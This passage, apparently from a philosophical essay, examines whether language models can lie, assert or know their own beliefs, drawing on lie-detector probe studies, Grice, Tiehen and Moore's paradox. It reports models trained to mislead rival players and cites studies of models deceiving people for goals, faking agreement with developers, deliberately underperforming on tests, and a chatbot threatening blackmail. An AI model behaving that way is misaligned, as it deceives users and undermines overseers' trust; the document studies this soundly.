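A probe that Jayabahu fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The probe could have learned to detect the rewarded answer instead of the true value, because the two are always the same with allies. They are always opposite with rivals, so a probe for the rewarded answer gets the truth exactly backwards there. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which means that the true value could still be read from the network and had not been replaced by the lie.

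Jayabahu points out that the prompt states the value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it, and that the study doesn't test whether the model uses what the probe detects. But the model must use the value somehow, since it couldn't be wrong every time by accident. Two other trained models, based on Llama and Mistral, gave rivals the same answer whatever the value was, so they were wrong about half the time and didn't need to know the value.

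von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied facts that models had learned in training. They told three models to play characters such as a flat-earther, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and asked questions that the characters would get wrong. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly, five times out of five, as ordinary assistants. The final collection has 8,916 responses.

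The researchers then placed the true and the false answer after the same instruction to play the character, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the instruction. Many earlier probes did much worse. One, which reads the network's state as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama 3.3 70B. Many of the earlier probes seem to have learned to detect obedience instead of truth. When von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" was true but broke the instruction, while "[11]" was false but followed it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and that one tended to mistake true for false, and false for true, on other questions.

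Von Klinski and colleagues therefore trained a new probe partly on examples in which the model was instructed to give a wrong answer. The probe scored 0.976 on Llama when true and false answers followed the same instruction, and at least 0.900 on the other two models. So these models seem to represent that the earth is not flat even while playing someone who thinks it is.

Each study has a weakness that the other lacks. The new probe reads the network at the end of an answer, so the network may have registered the falsehood only after producing it. Jayabahu's probes read the network just before it answers, but the fact they test for is in the prompt. Together the studies make a good case that a model can represent one thing and say another without malfunctioning, at least in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They don't show that these representations meet all four criteria for belief,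 because neither study intervened on the representations to test whether the model uses them.

### Error, role-play and insincerity

A model that says "The bridge is open" when it is closed may be doing any of three things.

| | What the model represents | What the sentence is for |
|---|---|---|
| Error | That the bridge is open, or nothing either way | Informing the driver |
| Role-play | That the bridge is closed | Playing a part, as in a story |
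| Insincerity | That the bridge is closed | Getting the driver to believe that it is open |

Researchers can rule out many errors by checking what a model says in other circumstances. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if someone has instructed the model to deceive and the model gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The paper's dataset also includes cases in which a model changes its answer under pressure. These are harder to classify, because pressure can lead a speaker either to lie or to change her mind.

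Probes don't distinguish role-play from insincerity, because in both cases the model represents what it says as false. Von Klinski and colleagues count both as lies, since the user reads the same falsehood either way. This classification is sensible for a safety tool, but an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying.

Role-play may also turn into error. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) discusses Chalmers's distinction between playing a role and realising it, which means becoming what one was pretending to be. It cites a 2025 finding by Slocum and colleagues that further training can implant false beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, though beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle. If training made a network treat the earth as flat in every context, its statements that the earth is flat would be mistakes rather than pretence.

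Calling a statement insincere requires knowing what the speaker is trying to achieve. Williams made a similar point about belief in general, using a man who walks confidently onto a bridge. Unless the man wants to avoid drowning, his walking onto the bridge doesn't show that he thinks it is safe. Likewise, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker's desires would explain why she says it to this hearer.

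Jayabahu's model doesn't clearly pass this test. It gave rivals false answers because training had rewarded it for doing so, and nothing in the game depended on whether the rivals believed them. A sensor display wired to show the opposite of the truth to drivers with foreign number plates would follow the same pattern.

Agents that pursue goals are better candidates. Von Klinski and colleagues cite studies in which models deceived people to achieve goals they had been given, pretended to share their developers' objectives, or deliberately did badly on tests. They also cite an August 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute as a case of models manipulating real people to advance their objectives. In such cases, the model's success depends partly on what a person believes, so the false statement makes sense as a means to an end. If the model chooses its words according to what will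 fool a particular person, a sceptic can't show that it isn't lying by saying that it is only continuing a familiar story about a scheming machine, because that explains only where it got the goal.

Williams's condition no longer clearly excludes language models, because some of them represent one thing and output another, seemingly for a purpose in some cases. It remains disputed whether they decide to do so in his full sense.

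### Intentions about a hearer

The other proposed attitude is more complicated. In 1957, Paul Grice argued that a speaker who means something by her words has three intentions, one built on another. Applied to an eyewitness who tells a driver that the bridge is closed, they are:

1. She intends the driver to believe that the bridge is closed.
2. She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
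3. She intends him to believe it partly because he recognises this.

The third intention distinguishes telling from showing. If she turns the driver's head so that he sees the barrier, he will believe that the bridge is closed whatever he thinks she intends. When she tells him, whether he believes it depends on his realising that she wants him to.

P. F. Strawson combined this idea with Austin's theory of speech acts in 1964. On an account of assertion based on his view, a speaker asserts that it is raining if she utters a sentence that conventionally means this, intending her hearer to believe it by recognizing that she intends him to. Like other belief accounts, this one has trouble with the suspect who keeps denying what the detectives have on film.

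Williams and Bayne cite some evidence that models have states resembling intentions. In 2023, Todd and colleagues found "function vectors", which represent tasks such as translating into Spanish or naming the opposite of a word. Inserting a vector could start its task, and interfering with the vector could stop it. But Grice and Strawson require an intention about what a hearer believes and what the hearer recognises in the speaker, and an intention to translate a word is not about anybody's mind.

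### Tiehen's causal argument

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Justin Tiehen argues from four premises that language models can't have intentions of this kind. He leaves open whether they have other intentions.

1. Language models learn only statistical associations, so they can't understand causation.
2. Theory of mind is a causal theory, which says how mental states cause behaviour and one another.
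3. Without this theory, a system has no concepts of belief, desire or intention.
4. To perform a speech act, a speaker must have intentions about other people's mental states.

It follows that language models perform no speech acts at all.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges questions about the world on a three-rung ladder. The lowest rung is for questions about association, such as how probable rain is given that people have prayed for it, P(rain | prayer). The second is for questions about intervention, such as how probable rain would be if somebody made people pray, P(rain | do(prayer)). The top rung is for questions about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

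Tiehen illustrates the difference with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains this, because droughts in Murcia tend to lead to both prayer and rain. If so, praying for rain doesn't make it more likely. The correlation alone fits both this explanation and the theory that prayer causes rain. In Pearl's view, a learner can't choose between them without starting from some causal assumptions, and standard language models start with none.

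For the next two premises, Tiehen uses a miniature theory of mind: bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Following a method of David Lewis's, one can replace the mental words with variables:

∃x∃y (damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting)

"Pain" then names whatever x is, and "anxiety" names whatever y is. Someone who had neither concept could learn both from this sentence, but only if she already understood "causes". Tiehen thinks that models don't understand "causes" and so can't learn what beliefs and intentions are.

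He imagines a church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests on social media. The chatbot could write "Please God, make it rain" on all the right occasions. In his view it still wouldn't be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

### Testing the premises

Text contains more than associations between events. A model trained on the economists' study would encounter both the correlation between prayer and rain and the explanation that drought causes both. Medical journals describe what happened when researchers gave one group a drug and another a placebo. Tiehen would say that the model learns only how the word "causes" goes with other words. But most people also learned from words that smoking causes cancer. They may already have had some idea of causation, which Tiehen thinks models lack, but the correlation between prayer and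 rain doesn't show that a model can't get that idea from text.

Models also learn by acting. In Jayabahu's game, the model produced an answer and received a reward that depended on it. This is information about intervention, because the model learns what follows from its own answer. A coding agent also intervenes, as the economists couldn't with the weather, when it undoes one change at a time to see which of them broke a program.

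Acting doesn't guarantee causal understanding. Tiehen notes that Pearl and his co-author put most animals on the lowest rung, although animals act on the world. Training by reward could give a model good habits without an understanding of why they work. But the first premise was supposed to show that models can't learn about causes even in principle. If their training includes interventions, that argument no longer applies, and the remaining question is what they have learned.

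The second premise is controversial among psychologists and philosophers. According to simulation theories, people often understand others by using their own minds as models. To predict what a driver will do when he hears that the bridge is closed, I can imagine hearing it myself and see what I would decide. I don't need a theory of how beliefs cause actions. Tiehen sets these theories aside and invites readers who accept them to consider what would follow if they were wrong. The omission matters especially for language models, because they are good at continuing text as many different characters would. Simulating a driver may still require the idea that he believes something the simulator doesn't, but that idea needn't come from a causal theory.

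The third premise sets a high standard for having a concept. Luke, the logic student who knew almost nothing about Peano, could still say something false about him. Similarly, someone might have the concept of belief while understanding only part of what beliefs do, such as that they lead people to look for things where they think they left them. Tiehen needs to say how much of the theory is necessary, since a model that understood even a little of it could have some intentions about beliefs.

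The fourth premise is the weakest. The toddler who says "Bridge closed!" seems to be telling people something, but Williams and Bayne think that children under three arguably can't represent mental states as such. They also cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on cruder methods than working out what others think. A shop assistant can say "We close at six" without intending the customer to recognise her intentions.

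Tiehen acknowledges that he assumes this premise without arguing for it, and that his argument may not work if assertions express beliefs and a speaker can express a belief without having the concept of belief. Of the five accounts of assertion discussed earlier, only the belief account clearly requires what he needs, although the common ground account may also require a speaker to keep track of what others accept. His argument therefore gives people who already accept Grice's or Strawson's view a reason to doubt that models assert things, but it gives others little reason to deny it.

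### Theory-of-mind tests

Language models do well on tests that psychologists designed to measure theory of mind. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Children then say where Sally will look for it. Those who answer "in the basket" appear to understand that she has a false belief.

Tiehen surveys results from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 was among the best models. GPT-4 passed a version of the false-belief test in which one person secretly moves another's file to a different folder. Michal Kosinski found that it matched six-year-old children on false-belief tasks. Strachan and colleagues found that leading models performed at or above human level on every task they tested except recognising a faux pas. Winnie Street and colleagues asked models and people questions about sentences with six layers of mental states, such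 as "I know that you believe that I want you to imagine…". GPT-4 answered 93 per cent correctly, and people answered 82 per cent correctly.

Tiehen admits that these results would refute his argument if they showed what they appear to show, because six-year-olds obviously assert things. He replies in two stages.

Tiehen first argues that a model could pass the tests without any theory of minds. Other people's pain is invisible, so a child has to infer it from crying. But in "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying". A model could learn which words go together and use that to answer questions about Sally. Tomer Ullman had found that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 do much worse, which suggested that it was relying on familiar examples. Tiehen doesn't rely on this finding, since later researchers tried to account for the problem.

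Tiehen's second point is that a system with a theory of mind would use it all the time, lying, pleading, threatening and bargaining to get what it wanted. He saw little sign of this. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did nothing further. Tiehen says that if models regularly lied or threatened blackmail to achieve their goals, this would be far better evidence of theory of mind than any test score.

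Tiehen, to his credit, says what would count against his position, but the evidence since then has tended to count against it. The cases that von Klinski and colleagues cite include deception in pursuit of a goal and the manipulation of real people. Tiehen mentions one of the earlier studies, in which a model appeared to fake agreement with its developers, and grants that it is relevant. He could reply that many of these cases come from artificial tests, or that models reproduce patterns of deceit from text. The first reply is reasonable, though it doesn't cover people manipulated outside a test. The second makes his position much harder to test, because he could say the same about anything a model did with words.

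The absence of lies and threats isn't strong evidence that a chatbot lacks a theory of mind. Most people with a theory of mind don't blackmail those they talk to, and developers train chatbots to be helpful and honest. A chatbot with a theory of mind might show it by noticing that a driver who asks about the bridge wants to reach the island, and telling him when the ferry leaves. But it might also mention the ferry only because ferries and bridges appear together in text. A better test would be to find a representation of the driver's beliefs inside the network, change it, and see whether the model explains things to him differently. Researchers could then apply Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to a model's representations of other people's beliefs as well as to its own beliefs.

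### Which acts need these attitudes

Relaying requires the fewest attitudes because the messenger only has to keep track of what the keeper said, which a machine with B-states could do.

A report doesn't obviously require more than a B-state either, if the state comes from an observation and the system understands the words. Williams's machine could enter "Bridge closed, 9:14" in a log that nobody reads, without intending anything about a reader. The entry would still be useful if the police later needed to know when the bridge closed.

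Grice's conditions are most plausible for testifying, because a speaker who invites a hearer to take her word for something normally wants him to recognize the invitation. Hinchman treats this intention as part of telling, so on his analysis a model without any concept of belief couldn't tell anyone anything. Lackey's definition is easier to satisfy, since it is enough that hearers reasonably take the words to convey the information.

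A speaker can claim something without believing it, but she has to keep the claim separate from what she thinks and recognise when someone challenges it. Models that can output one thing while representing another have part of the first ability. The second may involve only distinguishing objections from other remarks, such as requests for directions, which is much less than Grice required.

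## How much self-knowledge each act demands

A person can apparently believe something without knowing that she does, and a network may represent the bridge as closed even if the chatbot has no way of finding this out. Whether that matters depends on what a speaker has to know about herself. There are at least four things she might need to know:

- what she believes
- what she is doing in speaking, such as telling, guessing or reading aloud
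- how reliable she is on the subject
- what she has committed herself to

People can lack one of these kinds of self-knowledge while having others. A man who assures a friend that he is happily married may know that he is telling her something and still be wrong about what he thinks. The archaeologist who identifies potsherds at a glance doesn't know how reliable she is. Someone who signs a guarantee without reading it knows that she is signing something, but not what she may have to pay for.

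Philosophers have argued mostly about knowledge of one's own beliefs, largely because of a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s.

### Moore's paradox

Nobody can sensibly say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." If B(p) means that the speaker believes p, this Moorean sentence has the form p ∧ ¬B(p), which isn't a contradiction. People forget where they have been, so both halves could be true of me. The sentence is absurd only when I say it about my own present belief. My sister could say the same thing about me, and next year I could say that I had been to the pictures but hadn't believed it.

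*Assertion and Belief* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which goes back to Moore, that anyone who asserts something implies that she believes it. By asserting the first half of the sentence, I imply that I believe I went to the pictures, and in the second half I deny that I believe it. If I read the sentence aloud from a philosophy book, the absurdity disappears, because I imply nothing about my beliefs by reading aloud.

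Suppose a chatbot tells a driver, "The bridge is closed. As a language model, I have no beliefs." If the first sentence is an assertion of the kind Moore had in mind, the two together should sound as odd as his remark about the pictures. A driver who finds nothing odd in them may be treating the first sentence more like the words on a sensor display. But avoiding Moorean sentences doesn't show that a chatbot knows what it believes, because it learned from text by people who hardly ever write such sentences outside philosophy.

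### A speaker who is blind to his own beliefs

Sydney Shoemaker, who discussed the paradox in *Moore's paradox and self-knowledge* (1995) and other papers, thought that avoiding Moorean sentences shows a great deal in a fully rational person. He asked whether such a person could be self-blind, that is, whether he could have the concept of belief but learn what he believes only as other people do, by observing what he says and does. A self-blind person could learn that he thinks it is raining by noticing that he has put on a raincoat, just as a colour-blind person can learn from a book that grass is green.

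Shoemaker argued against the view that we find out what we believe through a kind of inner perception. He thought that if beliefs were as independent of our awareness as trees are of our seeing them, a rational person could have beliefs with no awareness of them. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, uses Shoemaker's character George to set out the argument that this is impossible.

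1. Suppose that George is rational but self-blind. The weather gives him good evidence that it is raining, while his own behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it.
2. One might expect him to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is."
3. Since he is rational, he sees that this would be an improper thing to assert, and he doesn't say it.
4. He also understands what belief is. If someone asks whether he believes that it is raining, he knows that he should say yes just when he would say yes to "Is it raining?"
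5. So nothing he says or does would give him away.
6. If self-blindness were possible, something could show that a person had it. So it isn't possible.

The last step sounds like behaviourism, since two people might behave alike and still have different minds. In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett describes Shoemaker's reply that evolution presumably gave us our capacity to know our own beliefs. If George could behave exactly as we do without it, the capacity would have given our ancestors no advantage, so it would be strange that we have it. Barnett has some sympathy with this reply but doesn't find it decisive. He thinks the mistake is in the fifth step, because George's behaviour would sometimes reveal that he lacks the capacity.

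In one of Barnett's examples, George takes an exam on which he has to mark the true statements in ink he can't erase. The first statement is that George doesn't currently believe it will rain. He does believe it will, but he has left his umbrella at home, which suggests that he doesn't. He marks the statement as true. Later he also marks "It will rain" as true. Someone who knew his own beliefs would not have marked the first statement.

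In another of Barnett's examples, a vendor has only one kind of umbrella left, which opens only if the customer didn't believe it would rain when he rented it. Someone who knows that he expects rain also knows that this umbrella will be useless to him. George expects rain too, but going by his behaviour, he thinks he is undecided, so he may well rent it.

Barnett agrees that George would avoid asserting a Moorean sentence, but thinks this is because assertion carries unusual risks. To use invented numbers, suppose that George loses nine points for marking a false statement as true and gains one for marking a true one. If a statement has probability c of being true, marking it earns him on average

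c − 9(1 − c)

points, which is positive only if c is above 90 per cent. Anyone who marks "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will" must then be nearly certain of rain, which is strong evidence that he believes it will rain. So the act of marking the sentence is evidence that its second half is false. George can work this out, and he leaves it unmarked. But if a false mark costs only one point, it pays to mark anything more likely than not. George might then mark the sentence while merely leaning towards rain, so his marking it tells him little about whether he believes it, and he has no reason to hold back.

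The umbrella case is the better example. In George's first exam, it is questionable whether a rational person would coordinate his answers, and Barnett admits that his verdict on the exam relies partly on his own explanation of Moore's paradox. If even one such case works, self-blindness could show in behaviour, and Shoemaker's argument fails.

Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, objects that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. A self-blind person lacks only the awareness. He can still know what he believes from third-person evidence, and Kind argues that this evidence is enough to explain why he avoids Moorean sentences. For example, George might notice that he is about to tell someone that it is raining and conclude that he probably believes it, which would give him self-knowledge, though not of the usual kind.

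Parrott agrees with Shoemaker that a rational person couldn't be self-blind, but disagrees about what this shows. Two things can be distinct even if a certain kind of creature can't have one without the other. He thinks the connection comes from being rational, not from the nature of belief. A rational person takes her beliefs to depend on her reasons for them. Suppose I conclude that I believe my neighbourhood is unsafe because I keep checking the locks and looking over my shoulder. My behaviour is good evidence that I have this belief, but not that the neighbourhood is unsafe. If I could learn about my beliefs only in this way, I would have to treat them as I treat other people's beliefs, as things that might persist whatever my reasons were.

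### Whether a language model could be George

A language model that was blind to its own states wouldn't refute Shoemaker, because George is fully rational and no existing model is. But it might still resemble George in the way that matters for speech acts, by talking about its beliefs much as everyone else does while being able to learn about them only in ways that outsiders can too.

The fourth step of Shoemaker's argument shows how easily this could happen. A driver asks the chatbot with the live traffic feed whether it believes the bridge is closed. The chatbot checks this morning's entry and answers yes. If the chatbot has a belief about the bridge, its answer is correct, but it reached that answer by considering the bridge, not itself. People often answer such questions the same way. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency" because we answer a question about our own minds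 by answering a question about the world.

Transparency helps less when a model's output differs from what it represents. The model that Jayabahu trained to mislead rivals gave them the wrong value every time, although probes could still find the right one in its network. If a rival asked it what it believed, and it answered the same way, it would presumably give the wrong value again. A human liar can silently ask herself the question first, but it isn't clear that a model has to do anything comparable before it writes its answer.

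A model may also have worse evidence about itself than George has. George has been watching himself all his life, while a chatbot at the start of a conversation may have almost no record of its own behaviour. Instead, it has a great deal of text about people and earlier chatbots. Its statements that it tends to be cautious or has double-checked something may be plausible descriptions of those people or chatbots rather than of itself.

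Parrott's explanation suggests that a model would be less like George if its statements about its beliefs depended on its reasons. They would, at least to some extent, if a change in the traffic feed changed both what the network represents about the bridge and what the chatbot says it believes about the bridge. But if training has taught the chatbot to say that it has no beliefs, it will say so whatever the network represents, and a driver can learn nothing about its state from that statement.

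### Speaking one's mind

Eric Marcus argues in three steps, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, that nobody can believe anything without knowing that she believes it. This thesis is even stronger than Shoemaker's.

1. Anyone who believes something is able to assert it honestly.
2. Anyone who is able to assert it honestly is able to avow the belief, which means saying with authority, and without relying on evidence, that she has it.
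3. Anyone who is able to avow a belief knows that she has it.

Self-deception seems to be a problem for the first step. Marcus imagines William, an obscure painter whose famous brother has disappeared. Galleries begin to take an interest in William, and deep down he believes that they only want to find his brother. Yet he tells his friends that he has finally succeeded, and becomes enraged if they doubt it. William can't honestly say what he believes, but Marcus argues that William still has the ability to do so and that dread prevents him from using it, as a bad headache might prevent a good student from doing well in an exam. Marcus also takes William's rage as evidence that William knows what he believes, because a belief he was unaware of shouldn't disturb him.

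The third step is about acting on a fact. Suppose a woman hears that people who share one of her beliefs do well on a certain dating site. If she can avow the belief, she can sign up because she has that belief, and Marcus thinks nobody can act because of a fact without knowing that fact.

The second step bears most directly on speech acts. Someone says that the subway is safe, a friend asks "So you actually believe the subway is safe?", and she answers "Oh, do I? I hadn't realised." We would no longer think she had asserted anything. Marcus's explanation is that people assert things intentionally, so an asserter has to know that she is putting something forward as what she believes, which requires the concept of belief.

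Small children are a problem for this step. Marcus accepts that the states we call beliefs in very young children differ from adult beliefs. If asserting also requires the concept of belief, a toddler who says "Bridge closed!" probably doesn't assert anything, which seems hard to accept. She may know that she is telling people about the bridge, rather than singing or playing a game, without knowing that telling has anything to do with belief. So it's plausible that a speaker must have some idea of what she is doing, but less plausible that she needs a philosophical account of it.

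In *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge*, Marcus and Schwenkler ask what kind of self-knowledge honesty requires. They start from the rule that one should assert only what one believes. A self-blind speaker might conform to this rule by luck, but they argue that she couldn't follow it, because she couldn't tell whether she believed what she was about to say.

They imagine a man who has repressed his belief that he had an unhappy childhood, and vary how he relates to it:

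- He tells a friend that his childhood was unhappy, thinking that this is a lie, in order to seem sympathetic.
- A psychic tells him that he believes his childhood was unhappy, and he accepts it.
- A skilled therapist tells him the same thing, on excellent evidence.
- He works it out himself, after noticing that his attention wanders whenever anyone mentions his childhood and that he avoids films about difficult ones.

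According to Marcus and Schwenkler, he can't honestly say "I had an unhappy childhood" in any of these cases, though by the end he knows that he believes it. He can honestly say only that he believes it. They compare two people who each believe that there is an elephant in the bathtub. Zoe calls the zookeeper, and Silas calls his psychiatrist. An honest assertion is like Zoe's call, because she acts on what she believes, whereas Silas acts on the fact that he believes it.

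This has an odd consequence for attempts to make chatbots honest by giving them access to their own states. Suppose that engineers fed a probe's output back into a chatbot's input, so that it could read that its network represents the bridge as closed. It would be in the same position as Silas or the therapist's patient. It could honestly report the reading, but it would be speaking about its mind, not speaking its mind. (If the network were reliable about bridges, the reading would also be evidence about the bridge, but so would a reading from anyone else's network.)

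The cases show that evidence about one's beliefs isn't enough for honesty, but they don't clearly show that honesty requires a better kind of self-knowledge. A simpler explanation is that an honest speaker says something because she believes it, much as Bernard Williams took a sincere assertion to be a direct expression of belief. The man's repressed belief plays no part in why he speaks to his friend. A speaker could also follow the rule without examining her beliefs, by asking herself whether the bridge is closed and saying that it is only if the answer is yes. Marcus and Schwenkler might reply that anyone who does this thereby knows what she believes. But then such knowledge is so easy to acquire that a chatbot answering from the traffic feed may have it too.

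### Whether rationality requires self-knowledge

Someone could accept that George is possible and still think he is somehow irrational. Many philosophers infer from Moore's paradox that a rational person has to know her own beliefs, just as she has to avoid contradictions. Barnett examines two further arguments for this conclusion and rejects both.

One argument starts from the fact that a Moorean proposition has to be false if anyone believes it of herself. If I believe that it is raining and that I don't believe it is raining, then I do believe it is raining, so the second part is false. It seems irrational to believe something that can't be true if one believes it.

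Barnett disagrees. In his example, Sylvie rationally trusts an oracle that has always been right. The oracle predicts that she won't now come to believe any new conjunction, meaning a proposition that joins two others with "and". Sylvie has excellent evidence both that this is today's prediction and that today's prediction is true. The conjunction of these two propositions will be false if she believes it. Barnett thinks she should believe it anyway, because her evidence supports it, although she will have reason to give it up as soon as she notices that she believes it. It would be different if she were choosing whether to press a button that gave her the belief, but she is considering whether the conjunction is true.

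He concedes that the case is tricky. One could say instead that Sylvie should believe each half without believing the whole. But then George could rationally believe that it is raining, and also that he doesn't believe it is raining, as long as he never put the two together. He would be wrong about his own mind without being irrational, and Moore's paradox would no longer support a requirement to know one's beliefs.

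The other argument is that Moorean assertions are irrational because the corresponding beliefs are. Barnett offers a rival explanation, using another exam with heavy penalties for mistakes. The exam includes the statement "I, Rachael, am extremely risk-averse," which Rachael believes on good evidence. But she also thinks that an extremely risk-averse person would never take a chance on marking it, so marking it would give her evidence that it is false. She therefore shouldn't mark it, although it is rational for her to believe it. In the same way, making a Moorean assertion gives the speaker evidence that it is false. This explanation doesn't assume that people have to know what they believe.

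Barnett concludes from these arguments that if rationality requires us to know our beliefs, this is a further requirement that needs its own support. So a chatbot that couldn't say what it believed wouldn't be irrational for that reason alone. The arguments don't prove that a self-blind person could be fully rational, and Barnett doesn't say that they do.

### Not knowing what one is saying

People also lack self-knowledge in a more ordinary way when they use words they don't properly understand. Mark McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, uses such cases to argue that different speech acts require different self-knowledge.

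He starts from a worry about externalism. If what my words mean depends partly on a history I know nothing about, I might not know what I am saying. Donald Davidson and Tyler Burge both replied that ordinary people can hardly fail to know this. For Davidson, I know what I am stating if I can say what would make it true, and I can do that by repeating my own words. If I say "Wagner died happy", I can add that this is true if and only if Wagner died happy. For Burge, I know what I am thinking if I can think that I am thinking it.

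McCullagh objects that this makes self-knowledge too easy. When we say that people don't know what they are saying, we don't mean that they can't quote themselves. A chatbot could produce a sentence like the one about Wagner for any words, even nonsense.

McCullagh's main example comes from Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. Perry Smith warns his partner, Dick Hickock, that "the ineffable happens", apparently thinking that "ineffable" means something like "unexpected". Hickock complains elsewhere that Smith uses "hundred-dollar words he doesn't half know the meaning of", but he doesn't deny that Smith is making statements or suggest that Smith is speaking a private language. So Smith has stated that the ineffable happens, but he believes that the unexpected happens.

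McCullagh defines an act he calls assertive belief-expression. A speaker performs it if she states that p, she intends her statement to express one of her beliefs, and that belief is a belief that p. Smith understands enough to make his statement, but not enough for it to be an assertive belief-expression.

McCullagh's general claim is that, for any kind of act, a speaker has the self-knowledge that goes with it if and only if she is performing an act of that kind. So she can make a statement while lacking the self-knowledge needed for a more demanding act. When we say that Smith didn't know what he was saying, we mean that he lacked the self-knowledge needed to express a belief with that content. We normally presume that speakers have this self-knowledge, because most people learn most of their words well enough.

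Other acts require less than stating does. In an example of Gareth Evans's, a man in a pub joins a conversation about Louis, whom he has never heard of, and asks what Louis did next. A week later he repeats the stories to somebody else. Evans thought the man's question in the pub was about Louis, but his later remarks didn't count as saying anything about Louis, because he was no longer sensitive to what anyone might find out about Louis. McCullagh replies that this makes the man seem like a parrot, although he could still recognise his companions from the pub and get news of Louis from them. He suggests that the man is passing along testimony, which requires less understanding than saying something oneself.

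At the other extreme, Frege complained that the mathematician Karl Weierstrass had only a hazy notion of what a number is. Weierstrass obviously held beliefs about numbers and expressed them. But one could define an act of "clear-asserting" that requires a firm grasp of the concepts involved, and by Frege's standard Weierstrass couldn't clear-assert anything about numbers.

McCullagh's general thesis seems right, and he calls it almost a truism, but it can't establish which acts a chatbot performs. If a chatbot makes statements, it automatically has the self-knowledge needed to make them, but we would first have to know whether it makes any. McCullagh uses "self-knowledge" to mean understanding what one is saying and doing, so his argument doesn't cover reliability or commitments.

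The Louis example is the most useful one for chatbots. A chatbot that summarises the highways agency's notice and links to it can check whether the agency has since changed the notice, just as the man in the pub can ask his companions for news of Louis. A chatbot that repeats something from training and cannot identify its source has no source to check for updates. It may be further from relaying testimony than the man is, even if it has far more information about bridges than he has about Louis.

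McCullagh doesn't seem to have applied the thesis to machines. The University of Guelph's *Mark McCullagh* page lists recent publications up to 2025, and none has a title about text-generating systems. But some of his later work is on scare quotes, which let a speaker use a word without endorsing it, as when a driver repeats the agency's word and says that the bridge is "temporarily" closed. According to the page, this device challenges the idea that people should believe what they assert, and it also calls into question whether they must understand all the words they use, according to another University of Guelph profile.

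### The five acts compared

A speaker needs more self-knowledge when she talks about herself. An eyewitness can report that a bridge is closed without thinking about her own beliefs, but to report that she believes it is closed, she needs some access to those beliefs. Likewise, a coding agent needs some access to what it has done to report which files it has read. The table at the end of this section therefore covers only statements about things other than the speaker.

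A speaker rarely needs to know how reliable she is to perform one of these acts, but knowing often helps her perform it well. A speaker who knows when she is likely to be wrong can say "I think" instead of "I'm certain". Of the philosophers discussed here, only Sellars requires this knowledge, which he makes a condition of reporting.

Knowledge of one's commitments matters most for testifying and claiming. It is hard to see how a speaker could take responsibility for a hearer's belief, or commit herself to answering challenges, with no idea that she was doing so. She doesn't have to know everything she is committed to, but if she had no idea that anyone could ask her to defend or withdraw her words, she would be in much the same position as the toddler at the bridge.

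| Act | What she believes | What she is doing | How reliable she is | What she has committed herself to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserting | Contested: Marcus makes it necessary, and Marcus and Schwenkler do so for honest assertion. Barnett denies that Moore's paradox shows that rational speakers need it | Contested: necessary for Marcus, but not on the function account | Unnecessary | Contested: Marsili leaves open whether she must commit herself knowingly |
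| Reporting | Unnecessary | Whether she is observing or remembering something, as opposed to imagining it | Contested: Sellars demands it, and Brandom lets other people supply it | Unnecessary |
| Testifying | Unnecessary | Contested: Hinchman's analysis requires an intention about the hearer, and Lackey's definition doesn't | Unnecessary | Contested: necessary if testifying means giving an assurance, as Moran holds. Graham's example of a small child counts against this |
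| Relaying | Unnecessary | That the words are someone else's, and whose. McCullagh and Evans disagree about what a speaker is doing when she repeats talk she barely understands | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, though she may have to answer for misquoting |
| Claiming | Unnecessary | That she is speaking in her own name | Unnecessary, though she needs some idea of what grounds she can offer | Necessary in outline. Brandom also holds her to consequences she hasn't noticed |

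## Tests of self-knowledge in language models

A language model can avoid Moorean sentences without knowing what it believes, but it might still understand what assertion requires of a speaker. Zheng and colleagues tested for this understanding in *Assertion and Belief*.

### Judging what Robin says

Zheng and colleagues took 200 simple propositions, such as that a side gate is closed, and made three sentences from each:

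- a Moorean sentence: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- a coherent sentence: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- a contradiction: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

In one test, 12 models were told to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement, and were asked whether what she said made sense. Eleven were open-weight models with up to 36 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often and contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

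None of the model families accepted the Moorean sentences more often when the researchers reworded them or put other material between the two halves, which suggests that the models weren't just recognising a well-known form of words. The researchers then kept the wording but had Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet at her teacher's request and add "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting made much less difference to the coherent sentence (6 and 15 points) and to "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (−4 and 10 points), whose first half isn't on the worksheet. So the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it out.

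### A speaker and a listener

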